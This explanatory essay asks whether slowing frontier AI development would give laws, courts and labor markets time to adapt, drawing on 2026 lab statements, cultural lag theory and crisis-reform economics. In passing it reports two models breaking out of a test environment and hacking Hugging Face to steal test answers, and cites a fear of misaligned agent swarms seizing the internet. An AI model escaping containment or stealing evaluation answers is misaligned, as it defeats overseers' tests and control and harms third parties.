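# Does slowing frontier AI buy time for institutions to adapt?

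## The claim that slowing AI buys time for institutions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies compete to build these models, and some of the people who run or work at them have proposed slowing the competition. One of their reasons is that laws, courts, regulators, schools and labor markets change slowly. They argue that these institutions would be better prepared for each new capability if the models improved more gradually. That holds only if institutions use the extra time, and there are decent grounds for suspecting that many don't act until a technology is widely used or has hurt somebody.

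### The calls of 2026

In June 2026, two leading AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), supported having a way to slow frontier AI so that society could keep up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also reported that the length of task AI models can reliably finish alone was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. (Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.) On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its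 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed, so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want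 a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed shortly before. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

The signers included senior figures such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but only a small share of the labs' staff. A count that Mowshowitz quoted put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes a comment from Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely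 difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Amodei soon went further than the statement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must now slow how fast they improve their models, though without halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Some modest slowing has already happened. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its frontier work in August over safety concerns. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

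### Time for research and time for institutions

People who want to buy time have two uses for it. Researchers could make the models safer, and legislatures, agencies, courts and employers could prepare for them. Most of the 2026 texts do not distinguish between these uses.

Amodei's main argument for a slowdown is that it would give alignment research more time. He recalls that the objection was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and he thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly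 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He adds more briefly that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time for public deliberation is surely good.

Others who called for pacing in the autumn also tended to emphasize alignment and safety. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Even the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), urged the labs to coordinate until alignment and safety had overtaken capabilities. Amodei gave better security and alignment as the main reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay.

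A slowdown might do a lot for alignment without doing anything for labor law, because different people do the work. A company that slows down can move its own researchers onto safety the same week, and the models they need to study are on its servers. But it can't make a legislature use the extra time. The two uses of that time therefore need separate evidence.

An *institution* is a law, court, agency, standards body, school system or labor-market arrangement that governs how people use a technology or who bears its burdens. *Adaptation* is a change in an institution, or in workers' jobs and skills, that reduces the harm or raises the benefit of a technology. Altman and Pachocki call a similar idea "AI resilience". Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had developed seatbelts, traffic laws, drivers' licenses, crash testing and roads.

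*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing technology into firms, households and governments. It can speed up while the frontier slows down, or the reverse. A *slowdown* here is any measure that lowers the rate at which frontier models improve, and a *pause* is a slowdown that temporarily reduces that rate to zero. Policies aimed at diffusion can also buy time, without slowing the frontier. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, partly to buy time by slowing job loss.

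### Four links in the argument

For a slowdown at the frontier to leave institutions better adapted, four things have to be true.

1. The slowdown delays the thing that institutions have to deal with.
2. Institutions work on it during the delay.
3. Their work is of use for the technology that eventually arrives.
4. Later catch-up does not cancel the delay.

Slowing frontier AI would delay the problems that come from future models but not those that come from existing ones, which may account for much of what institutions face. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities froze at the level of mid-2026. Its evidence is Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, in which the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. The bottleneck in cyber defense then moved from finding flaws to patching them. A freeze at that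 point would have prevented a better model from finding still more flaws, but it would not have reduced the number already waiting for patches. Even so, Anthropic judges that, of the three futures it considers, a stall in capabilities would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in a datacenter. This describes the mismatch in speed well, but it is weaker evidence that Congress would spend additional years working on AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that regulators are short of time. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive in enforcing rules against AI companies and holding them liable for harm. If she is right,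 regulators lack the will to act, and a delay does not change that. The companies would also be active during the delay. Karpf expects the industry to capture outside evaluators that have no government force behind them, as happened to the auditor Arthur Andersen at Enron.

Extra years help institutions most with work whose value does not depend on the details of the next model, such as hiring technical staff or collecting better labor statistics. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew the exact form AI's risks would take, so a law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the main dangers. He runs a company that such a law would bind, which is a reason to discount the point a little, but he reports the same problem with rules that Anthropic wrote for itself. If those rules set a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he thinks it very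 likely that unimportant items would take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks would not be on the list. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a statute than in a company's voluntary policy.

Institutions can lose the time a slowdown gives them in two ways. Chips and research ideas can pile up while the leading developers hold back, so that their models improve unusually fast afterwards. Another developer can also reach the same capability first. Anthropic warns that a slowdown which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe, and that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. How much this second problem matters depends on the *follower lag*, the time a trailing developer takes to match a frontier capability. If a rival reaches the capability on the original date, regulators gain no time, because it makes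 little difference to them whose model it is.

### What a delay buys

It helps to have a definition that could come out negative. What a delay buys is the adaptation complete when a capability arrives with the delay, minus the adaptation complete when it arrives without it. Suppose the capability would arrive in year *T* and the slowdown adds *d* years. Write *A₀(t)* for the adaptation complete by year *t* in the world without a slowdown, and *A₁(t)* for the same quantity in the world with one. Then:

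*gain = A₁(T + d) − A₀(T)*

The two worlds have separate curves because slowing the technology may also change how fast institutions move.

In a hypothetical case, society needs ten reforms to cope with a capability due in four years, and a slowdown would delay that capability by two years. How much the extra two years help depends on what drives the reforms.

*Time-driven* adaptation progresses as time passes, regardless of how fast the technology advances. For example, an agency may recruit and train specialists at a steady rate. At 1.5 reforms a year, institutions finish six by year four and nine by year six.

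*Harm-driven* adaptation proceeds only after visible damage or a crisis. In the example, institutions still complete 0.5 reforms a year before any harm occurs, so they have finished two by year four and three by year six.

*Use-driven* adaptation happens only as people gain experience with the technology. If that experience grows in step with capability, institutions will have learned the same amount by the time models reach a given level, whenever that happens. Suppose that is enough for five reforms.

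| What drives adaptation | Complete on arrival in year 4 | Complete on arrival in year 6 | What the delay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, at 1.5 reforms a year | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Harm, at 0.5 a year beforehand | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Use that tracks capability | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Small changes to the example's assumptions can change these numbers considerably. If a rival developer delivers the capability in year five, half the delay is gone and the time-driven gain drops from 3 to 1.5. If a third of those extra reforms also turn out to address the wrong problem, the gain drops to 1. An institution that completes 2.5 reforms a year would finish all ten by year four and might not need the delay. The zero for use-driven adaptation could also change, because people may keep learning from the models they already have during the two extra years. Use-driven adaptation would then look partly time-driven.

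In the harm-driven case, suppose the pace of reform rises to three a year once the capability arrives and does damage. Without a slowdown, institutions have finished two reforms when the capability arrives in year four, and eight by year six. With a slowdown, the capability arrives in year six, when they have finished three. The definition compares the two worlds at arrival because a comparison in year six would make the slowdown appear to have held reform back, while ignoring the two years of damage that led to the extra reforms. Even when the worlds are compared at arrival, a delay can do harm. If a slower frontier makes politicians relax and the pace falls to 0.25 reforms a year, institutions will have finished only 1.5 by year six, half a reform fewer than they would have finished by year four without the slowdown.

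### Time, pressure or contact

The argument that institutions need time is strongest for processes that have a fixed minimum length. Anthropic points out that more intelligence would not shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects, or allow elections sooner than a constitution dictates. Arms-control verification took decades because states had to build trust as well as equipment. Slowness can also be deliberate. Amodei notes that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best for them not to use these hastily. In June he thought that early policy moves on AI were at least a year behind the technology. If so, a one-year delay might let policy catch up, provided the work was already under way. The fact that a process takes a long time does not by itself give institutions a reason to start it.

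Institutions may need pressure as well as time to adapt, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Amodei, who wants a slowdown. He says that for years people worried about AI could not persuade policymakers to act, because what the models could do at the time seemed about as important as a consumer app or a cryptocurrency. Then Mythos Preview made the cyber risk plain, the public turned against unregulated AI, and policymakers became "unusually open to forward-looking actions". Amodei says the Hugging Face break-in was one of two things that convinced him to call for slower progress. On this view, slowing the frontier would delay both the danger and the alarm that leads institutions to act, so they would do about as little with the extra time as they did in the years before.

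Relying on pressure is risky because the first serious harm may be very large. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one behind the break-in, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess from an interested party, but lawmakers who wait for proof would get it only after damage they could not undo. Reforms made in a crisis may also be bad, which was Sawyer's reason for signing.

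A different answer is that institutions need contact with the technology. This is the case for gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls that worry misplaced, but credits the episode with leading the company to release each model in turn, so that society can contend with one level of capability before the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening and experience the benefits and downsides, then adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low.

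The argument depends on AI improving without large jumps. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) makes the same point: if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, but if it is discontinuous, safety lessons come from treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the document's approach to the burden of proof pushed the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company that sells access to its models has an obvious motive to favor release, but that motive does not affect whether people regulate a technology better once they have used it.

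Slowing AI is compatible, up to a point, with letting people learn from using it. Altman writes that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time", and he expects periods when developers must solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. If companies slow development but keep releasing whatever they build, people have longer with each model and the next step is smaller. If companies slow only their releases and keep training privately, regulators will be learning from models that fall further behind the ones they will eventually have to govern.

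## Theories of why laws and customs lag behind technology

Sociologists and lawyers have several theories of why institutions fall behind technology. The theories differ on the cause, so they also differ on whether slowing a technology would let institutions catch up. The oldest well-known theory is *cultural lag*, which the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922.

### Cultural lag

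Ogburn divided culture into material culture, meaning things such as houses, factories and machines, and adaptive culture, meaning the customs, laws and policies through which people adjust to those things. He thought that in modern times material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, during which the two fit together badly. People could, in his view, work out an adaptation in advance, but only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

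Ogburn's main example was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. When most people farmed or worked by hand, accidents were few, and an injured person could sue whoever had been negligent. He thought this worked tolerably well. As industry grew, judges developed three defenses for employers, beginning with an English case in 1837 and an American one in 1841. An employer did not have to pay if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. Some states later weakened these defenses, without much effect. In a New York study of 902 temporary disabilities, 397 workers received nothing and another 304 received less than half their losses. Workers' compensation laws replaced the lawsuits with almost automatic payments and, by making accidents a cost of production, gave employers a reason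 to prevent them.

Ogburn measured the lag in workers' compensation laws from when they became necessary to when states passed them. Hardly any state had such a law before 1910, but nearly all the highly industrialized states did by the end of 1915. It was harder to date when the laws became necessary, because nobody had counted accidents in the nineteenth century. Ogburn therefore estimated them. About 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870. He applied a death rate from 1913, about one per thousand workers a year, and got 3,500 deaths in 1870, plus about 100,000 injuries that disabled somebody for four weeks or more. On the same assumption, 300,000 men would have died between 1870 and 1910. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was about half a century.

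Lack of time probably does not fully explain why American legislators were slow to pass workers' compensation laws. They could have copied Germany's 1884 scheme, and Ogburn himself says that ignorance of the idea did not cause the delay. Some of the causes he lists involve time, such as most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Others are political. The workers who needed the laws were only one class among several, and he doubted that the delay would have been so long if everyone had been at risk. Courts also struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. The speed of the technology does not explain very well why Germany, Britain and the United States, which all had modern industry, passed their laws in the 1880s, 1890s and 1910s respectively.

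*Sources of Social Change*, a textbook chapter, says that American lawmakers and manufacturers finally acted because of the number of accidents, labor protest and the fear of huge jury awards. Ogburn's figures suggest that such awards were rare, though a few might have been enough to frighten employers. If this account is right, slower industrialization might not have saved many lives, because the harm itself prompted the reform. If reform would have taken 45 years regardless, halving the annual deaths would have halved the number of people who died before it. But if legislators acted only after a certain number of workers had died, halving the annual deaths would have doubled the wait, and just as many people would have died.

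Ogburn expected inventions to keep accelerating and lags to pile up, possibly until a revolution dealt with many of them at once. In 1922 he proposed faster adjustment as the remedy. In 1933 a presidential committee whose research he directed also recommended "slowing up the changes which occur too rapidly" (Godin 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). Many people at the time blamed machines for the unemployment of the Depression. *Time* magazine reported talk of a "research holiday" to give economics a chance to catch up with science. *World Chaos*, a book on the responsibility of science, objected that stopping research would only slow change, because people would go on spreading and applying what they already knew.

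By 1937 Ogburn thought that inventions already spread slowly enough to leave time for study and planning. He and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan had estimated that the median invention took 33 years to go from conception to commercial readiness. The history of workers' compensation suggests that governments did not use this time well.

Critics accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes a hard version, in which technology governs social structures, from a soft one, in which people can still make decisions about the outcome. If the hard version were true, slowing technology would also slow institutions, so a delay would do little to help them catch up. Godin finds plenty of determinism in Ogburn's writing but defends him, arguing that he was tracing one cause among several. From the mid-1940s, Ogburn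 stressed the other causes and described technology's influence as probabilistic, leaving people some freedom of choice. His own example of machine accidents supports the soft version, since machines created the problem in every industrial country but countries dealt with it at different times.

### Measuring a lag

Ogburn's estimate that workers' compensation in the United States lagged by half a century depends on when one thinks the country should have acted. The lag to 1915 is 65 years if counted from 1850, 45 if counted from 1870, and 31 if counted from 1884, when Germany had shown how to do it. Anyone who thought it would have been enough to abolish employers' three common-law defenses against injury suits would measure the lag to a different law.

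Ogburn saw much of this problem. He wrote that adaptation is a matter of degree, that many changes are too gradual to date, and that an old arrangement appears to lag as soon as anyone thinks of a better one. He replied that a lag is still real when its start and end are unclear. That is a fair answer about dates, but it doesn't help when people disagree about the goal. For example, he also wrote that American unions had been slow to organize by industry instead of by craft, which left them weaker than the large corporations they faced, but a factory owner probably wouldn't have called this a lag.

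Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, argues that the concept of cultural lag stayed popular because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the concept entirely. She says Ogburn chose his cases in a biased way and assumed that the parts of a culture belong together and that change is progress. Brinkman and Brinkman, who defend the theory, acknowledge the common complaint that a theory containing "lags" can fit almost any facts. They reply that it identifies and explains social problems and helps people anticipate new ones. It would do this more convincingly if its users said in advance what would count as laws and customs keeping up with technology.

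Comparing countries avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't require deciding when a law should have changed. The United States adopted workers' compensation laws about 30 years after Germany, whatever the right date was. Calculating how much a slowdown would help institutions adapt doesn't require a start date either, but it does require deciding which reforms to count.

### The dilemma of control

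Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a problem that extra time might not solve. Early in a technology's life, governments can change it fairly easily, but they don't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they do, people have built their businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that governments learn about the effects late because early technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy and scale them.

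If knowledge of a technology's effects and its entrenchment both depend solely on use, slowing its spread just postpones both. A delay helps only if people can learn more about those effects without further use, for example from laboratory tests or from harms that take years to appear.

Suppose a product harms people five years after they start using it. If the number of users doubles every year, it will have grown 32-fold by the time the first harm appears, compared with fourfold if it doubles every two and a half years. Regulators would learn of the harm on the same date in both cases, but with slower growth they would have far fewer people to protect and far less to undo. Holding the product back for five years would keep it easy to control, but nobody would discover the harm during that time.

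Collingridge wanted governments to assume that they were ignorant of a technology's effects and to make decisions that they could easily correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. He defined a decision as easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can quickly undo. He also recommended keeping alternatives available. He blamed the inflexibility of mature technologies on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale.

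A slowdown at the AI frontier might ease one of these causes, the competition between developers, but it would also give companies and governments more time to build existing models into their work. OpenAI's case for gradual release relies on the first half of the dilemma, but the second half is a reason to worry about the same policy. A hospital that has reorganized its records around one company's model may find that model harder to replace after a two-year pause than before. A rule requiring the hospital to keep a workable alternative would be closer to what Collingridge had in mind.

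### The pacing problem

More recent writers on law call the mismatch in speed the *pacing problem*. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) write in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* that the gap is widening because science and technology have sped up in recent decades while legal and ethical oversight has slowed.

Slowing the technology deals with only one of these trends. An agency that once took three years to write a rule and now takes six would be further behind than it used to be, even if the technology it regulates advanced no faster than before. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a commentator's essay, adds that citizens quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and that government has become more dysfunctional. If dysfunction is a large part of the problem, a few extra years will do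 little good unless governments also fix whatever made them slow. Some chapters in Marchant's volume cover alternatives to ordinary legislation, such as codes of conduct and regulation based on broad principles.

Some lawyers reject the premise. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, insists that "Law can keep up", and that it is often far ahead of technology.

### Four legal problems

Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, complains that people who say the law can't keep up seldom define keeping up. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she points out that most new technologies don't need new laws. For example, killing somebody with a newly designed device is still murder. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) replaces the image of a race between law and technology with four separate problems. She does not ask how a delay would affect them, but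 her examples suggest that it would help with some much more than others.

Some technologies need special laws. Cars needed traffic rules, and some governments required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilization. Extra time helps legislators write such laws if they know roughly what people will do with the technology and have already begun work.

It can also be unclear how existing law applies to a new technology. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then ruled that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the couple's interests. Judges can settle such questions only when somebody brings a dispute, so the technology must be in use, but it need not be widespread. *Distinguishing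 law and behavioral change* (2006) notes that the first case about harm to an embryo arose from events in 1973, about five years before the first IVF birth. Early railroad cases likewise came well before railroads were a regular means of transport. If a technology spreads slowly after its first use, courts may be able to settle the main questions while they affect few people.

An existing rule may cover too much or too little. Ogburn's example includes the defense that workers accept the risks of their job, which entered American railroad law in an 1842 case. The court reasoned partly that workers were best placed to keep each other safe. Air brakes and automatic couplers later made railroads better placed to protect workers, but the railroads had little incentive to buy them. In 1890, only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. In 1893, Congress required certain safety devices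 and denied the defense to railroads that did not use them.

More drafting time does little to solve this problem, because legislators can't allow for inventions nobody has thought of. Bennett Moses imagines a law that requires a particular kind of brake. A law that specified a stopping distance instead would treat all existing brakes alike, but it would still wrongly exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit.

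Finally, technology can make a rule obsolete. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child if the two lived together and he was not impotent. Lawyers began using blood tests as evidence in paternity suits in the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980. A slowdown would help even if legislators did nothing, because existing rules would go out of date more slowly. But extra time does not guarantee that legislators will update a rule, since California took several decades to make a fairly simple change.

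### When waiting produces better law

Acting early can also produce bad law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect established companies, suppress experiments and replace long-standing principles with brittle rules. It contends that the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, already work better.

Some of the cases that Bennett Moses collects support this. In 1992 Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. The law was so narrow that it did not cover most of the copying people later did over the internet. Rules on evidence turned out better. Under an old rule, courts could admit a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original or the first permanent copy. Printouts failed this test because computers constantly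 overwrite their records, but many courts changed the rule once parties to real cases brought them printouts.

Waiting did little harm in that case, because the worst outcome was probably an occasional unfair trial. It did great harm to railroad and factory workers. The common law also had decades to deal with their injuries, and judges spent some of that time developing defenses for employers. Waiting for experience is therefore a much better policy when mistakes are small and the people they hurt can win in court.

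Even the successful cases are weak evidence for delaying a technology. Lawmakers did better because they waited to see how people used the technology, and a delay before anyone uses it does not provide that experience. The federal rules on pretrial disclosure date from the 1930s, and their drafters almost certainly did not foresee computers. In 1970, when computers were in common use, rulemakers added electronic data to the material parties must disclose. If computers had arrived ten years later, the original drafters would probably have written the same rules.

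## Whether institutions reform only after a crisis

American states took decades to pass workers' compensation laws, and governments with high inflation or growing debts often delay reform too. They keep policies that everyone knows must end, sometimes for years, and then change course during an emergency. Many economists think governments adopt painful reforms mainly when a crisis makes it too damaging to go on without them, an idea called the *crisis hypothesis*. If the same is true of the institutions that deal with AI, they will adapt mostly in response to harm.

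### The war of attrition

Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain how sensible people can put off a reform that all of them want. The paper, which came out in a journal in 1991, is about stabilization, meaning a change of policy that ends a large budget deficit or high inflation. In its model, two groups agree that taxes must rise but disagree about who should pay them. The delay arises in five steps:

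1. The government loses revenue and covers the deficit partly by borrowing and partly by printing money. The resulting inflation hurts both groups.
2. To end it, one group must concede, which means paying more than half of the new taxes.
3. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. The other group might be about to concede, so it can be worth waiting.
4. The groups that suffer most concede early. Each month without a concession is therefore evidence that the other group is tough, and the hope of winning fades.
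5. Eventually one group expects to lose more by waiting than it can gain, and it concedes.

The moment of concession comes when

*p × G = c*

Here *p* is the chance that the other group concedes in the next year, *G* is what a group gains if the other concedes first, and *c* is the cost of another year of stalemate. If winning is worth $10 billion to a group and a year of stalemate costs it $1 billion, it will hold out as long as it thinks the other side has more than a 10% chance of conceding within the year.

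Both groups would settle at once if they had to split the taxes equally, because neither could gain by waiting. They wait longer when the split is more unequal. They would also settle at once if each knew the other's costs, because the weaker group would know it would lose.

Lowering the cost of waiting delays agreement. If a year of stalemate costs the group in the example only $500 million, it will hold out until the chance of winning falls to 5%, and its rival will be more patient too. Alesina and Drazen's example is indexation, which links wages and other payments to prices. This makes inflation easier to live with, so countries with indexation should take longer to stabilize. Under the model's simplest assumptions, halving the share of the deficit that the government covers through inflation doubles the expected wait.

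Employers and workers could get into a similar stalemate over who should pay to retrain people whose jobs AI takes. A slowdown that halved the yearly damage might then double the time they took to settle, though it would not reduce job losses from existing models. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) note in *Who Adjusts and When?* that foreign aid may also delay stabilization if it benefits all the competing groups, because it makes life easier for them, but may bring it forward if it strengthens one side.

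In the model, a stalemate that hurts people can end without a crisis, simply because enough time has passed. Alesina and Drazen think this happened in several countries. In France, Raymond Poincaré's successful program of 1926 was much like the one that had failed in 1924. In Israel, the program that ended inflation in 1985 included many measures the government had previously rejected. But Hamann and Prati studied countries with inflation above 40% a year and did not find that stabilization became more likely over time. They suspected that indexation and similar arrangements had made the inflation bearable.

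An agreement reached this way can be very unfair. The French stabilization of 1926 and the Italian one of 1922–24 both coincided with the right consolidating its power, and in both countries the working class bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

### Getting governments to pay attention

The war of attrition model explains delay among people who agree that something must be done. But much of the argument about AI is over whether there is a serious problem. Political scientists attribute delay in such cases to the fact that governments can pay attention to only a few subjects at a time.

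Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the term *punctuated equilibrium* to American policy in 1993. On most subjects, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups makes the decisions, and policy hardly changes for years. When the subject attracts wider attention, outsiders get involved and policy can change abruptly. In this theory, pressure for reform may build for a long time without changing policy much, so a lack of visible progress doesn't prove that nothing is happening.

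John Kingdon's theory of *policy windows* gives quiet periods a larger role in reform. He thought that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely independently. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the political mood changes, and advocates then have a short time to attach their solution to the problem. They need a workable proposal by then, and specialists can spend the preceding years developing it and getting other people used to the idea. Because an election can open a window as well as a disaster can, Kingdon's theory is more favorable to a slowdown than a strict version of the crisis hypothesis is.

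Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as *focusing events*, sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. In MIT course notes, Mowl summarizes why Birkland thinks these events help people who want change. Attention tends to make people more critical of current policy. A sudden event also gives the groups in power little time to present it favorably, and it helps their opponents recruit members and organize protests.

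These advantages depend partly on the event being sudden. If AI gradually reduced hiring in one occupation after another, there might never be a day when the public noticed. A slowdown could prevent some disasters by making changes more gradual, but it could also leave other problems without an event to draw attention to them.

### Tests of the crisis hypothesis

Dani Rodrik objected to the crisis hypothesis in 1996, arguing that governments have little reason to reform policies that are working, so it is hardly surprising that reforms follow trouble. The hypothesis may also be unfalsifiable. If a country in crisis reforms, that counts as evidence for the hypothesis, and if it doesn't, a supporter can say the crisis wasn't bad enough. A fair test requires defining "crisis" and "reform" before looking at what happened.

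In 2001, Allan Drazen and William Easterly tried to test whether crises lead to reform. They took the countries in the worst tenth on some measure, such as inflation, and checked whether these countries later overtook others that had been doing better. This is a more demanding test than checking whether they improved, since very bad figures tend to improve anyway. Countries with extreme inflation did overtake others, as did those with a large black market premium (the gap between the official and unofficial price of foreign currency). They found no such reversal for budget deficits or economic growth.

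Alesina and colleagues used yearly data on a large sample of rich and developing countries from 1960 to 2003. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit or inflation was in the worst quarter of all observations, meaning a deficit of at least 4.75% of GDP or inflation of at least 14.05%. They estimated how much the deficit or inflation changed over the next one to four years, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

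Deficits fell by an extra 1.5% of GDP in the year after a crisis in countries without a directly elected president, and by 3.4% in countries with one. Less constrained governments also cut deficits more. On a scale of constraints from one to seven, the estimates imply a cut of about 3.7% of GDP for the least constrained governments and 1.4% for the most constrained. Deficits also fell more when the next election was further away. International Monetary Fund programs had no consistent effect on deficits.

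These results fit the war of attrition model, in which a strong government can end the stalemate by overruling its opponents. They are weaker evidence that crises cause reform. Alesina and colleagues warn about reverse causality, since without a crisis there would be nothing to stabilize. A deficit in the worst quarter will also often shrink when the economy recovers, even if no law changes. Such recoveries probably explain some of the 1.5%, but they less easily explain the difference between types of government.

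Later researchers have tried to measure reforms directly, and they disagree. Duval, Furceri and Miethe (2018), in *The Needle in the Haystack*, support the hypothesis. They used a record of when 26 advanced economies made major changes to job protection, unemployment benefits and the regulation of network industries between 1970 and 2013. Researchers have proposed many causes of reform, and the results can depend on which ones are included, so Duval and colleagues averaged their estimates over many combinations of causes.

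They found that high unemployment, recession or an open economic crisis made reform more likely in all four areas they studied (counting job protection for regular and temporary workers as separate areas). If unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of a major reform of regular workers' job protection rose by about five points, twice the average annual probability, which must therefore have been about 2.5%. Even with the increase, more than nine years in ten would pass without such a reform. Countries were also more likely to reform when others did so or when they faced formal outside pressure, such as the conditions for joining the European Union, and both can happen without a crisis at home.

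Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They matched 306 banking, inflation and debt crises in 70 countries with seven indices of economic liberalization between 1973 and 2006. Each index runs from zero to one, with higher scores usually meaning less government intervention. They compared countries in the five years from the start of a crisis with other countries and periods. After a crisis, the indices fell by 0.036 for banking, 0.040 for trade payments and 0.050 for capital movements, or between 6% and 9% of their average levels. The other four indices showed no significant change.

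Democracies showed no statistically significant change on any index. The declines were concentrated in autocracies, where four of the seven indices fell by 0.06 to 0.08. Gokmen and colleagues think autocrats feared being overthrown and tried to please powerful business interests. In democracies, crises made both political instability and IMF intervention more likely, which may have pushed governments toward different policies.

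The disagreement is partly over what counts as reform. A government that restricts capital flows after a financial panic has moved backward on these indices, but it may have learned from the panic. Adapting to AI would often mean adding rules, so a study of whether governments removed rules is a poor guide to whether they would adapt. The study is still evidence against the general claim that crises break deadlocks. If they did so reliably, democracies should have moved in one direction or the other. But more than half of the country-years in the sample fell within five years of a crisis, leaving few calm years for comparison.

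The kind of crisis may matter too. *Crises, What Crises?* (2006) covers trade and labor market liberalization in more than 100 countries between 1950 and 2000, and finds that political crises did more to bring about reform than economic ones. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) survey the literature and conclude that nobody yet fully understands how crises are supposed to produce reform. Together, the tests suggest that bad times make some reforms more likely, particularly in labor markets and when inflation is very high, but they do not show that governments reform only in bad times.

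### Regulation after disasters

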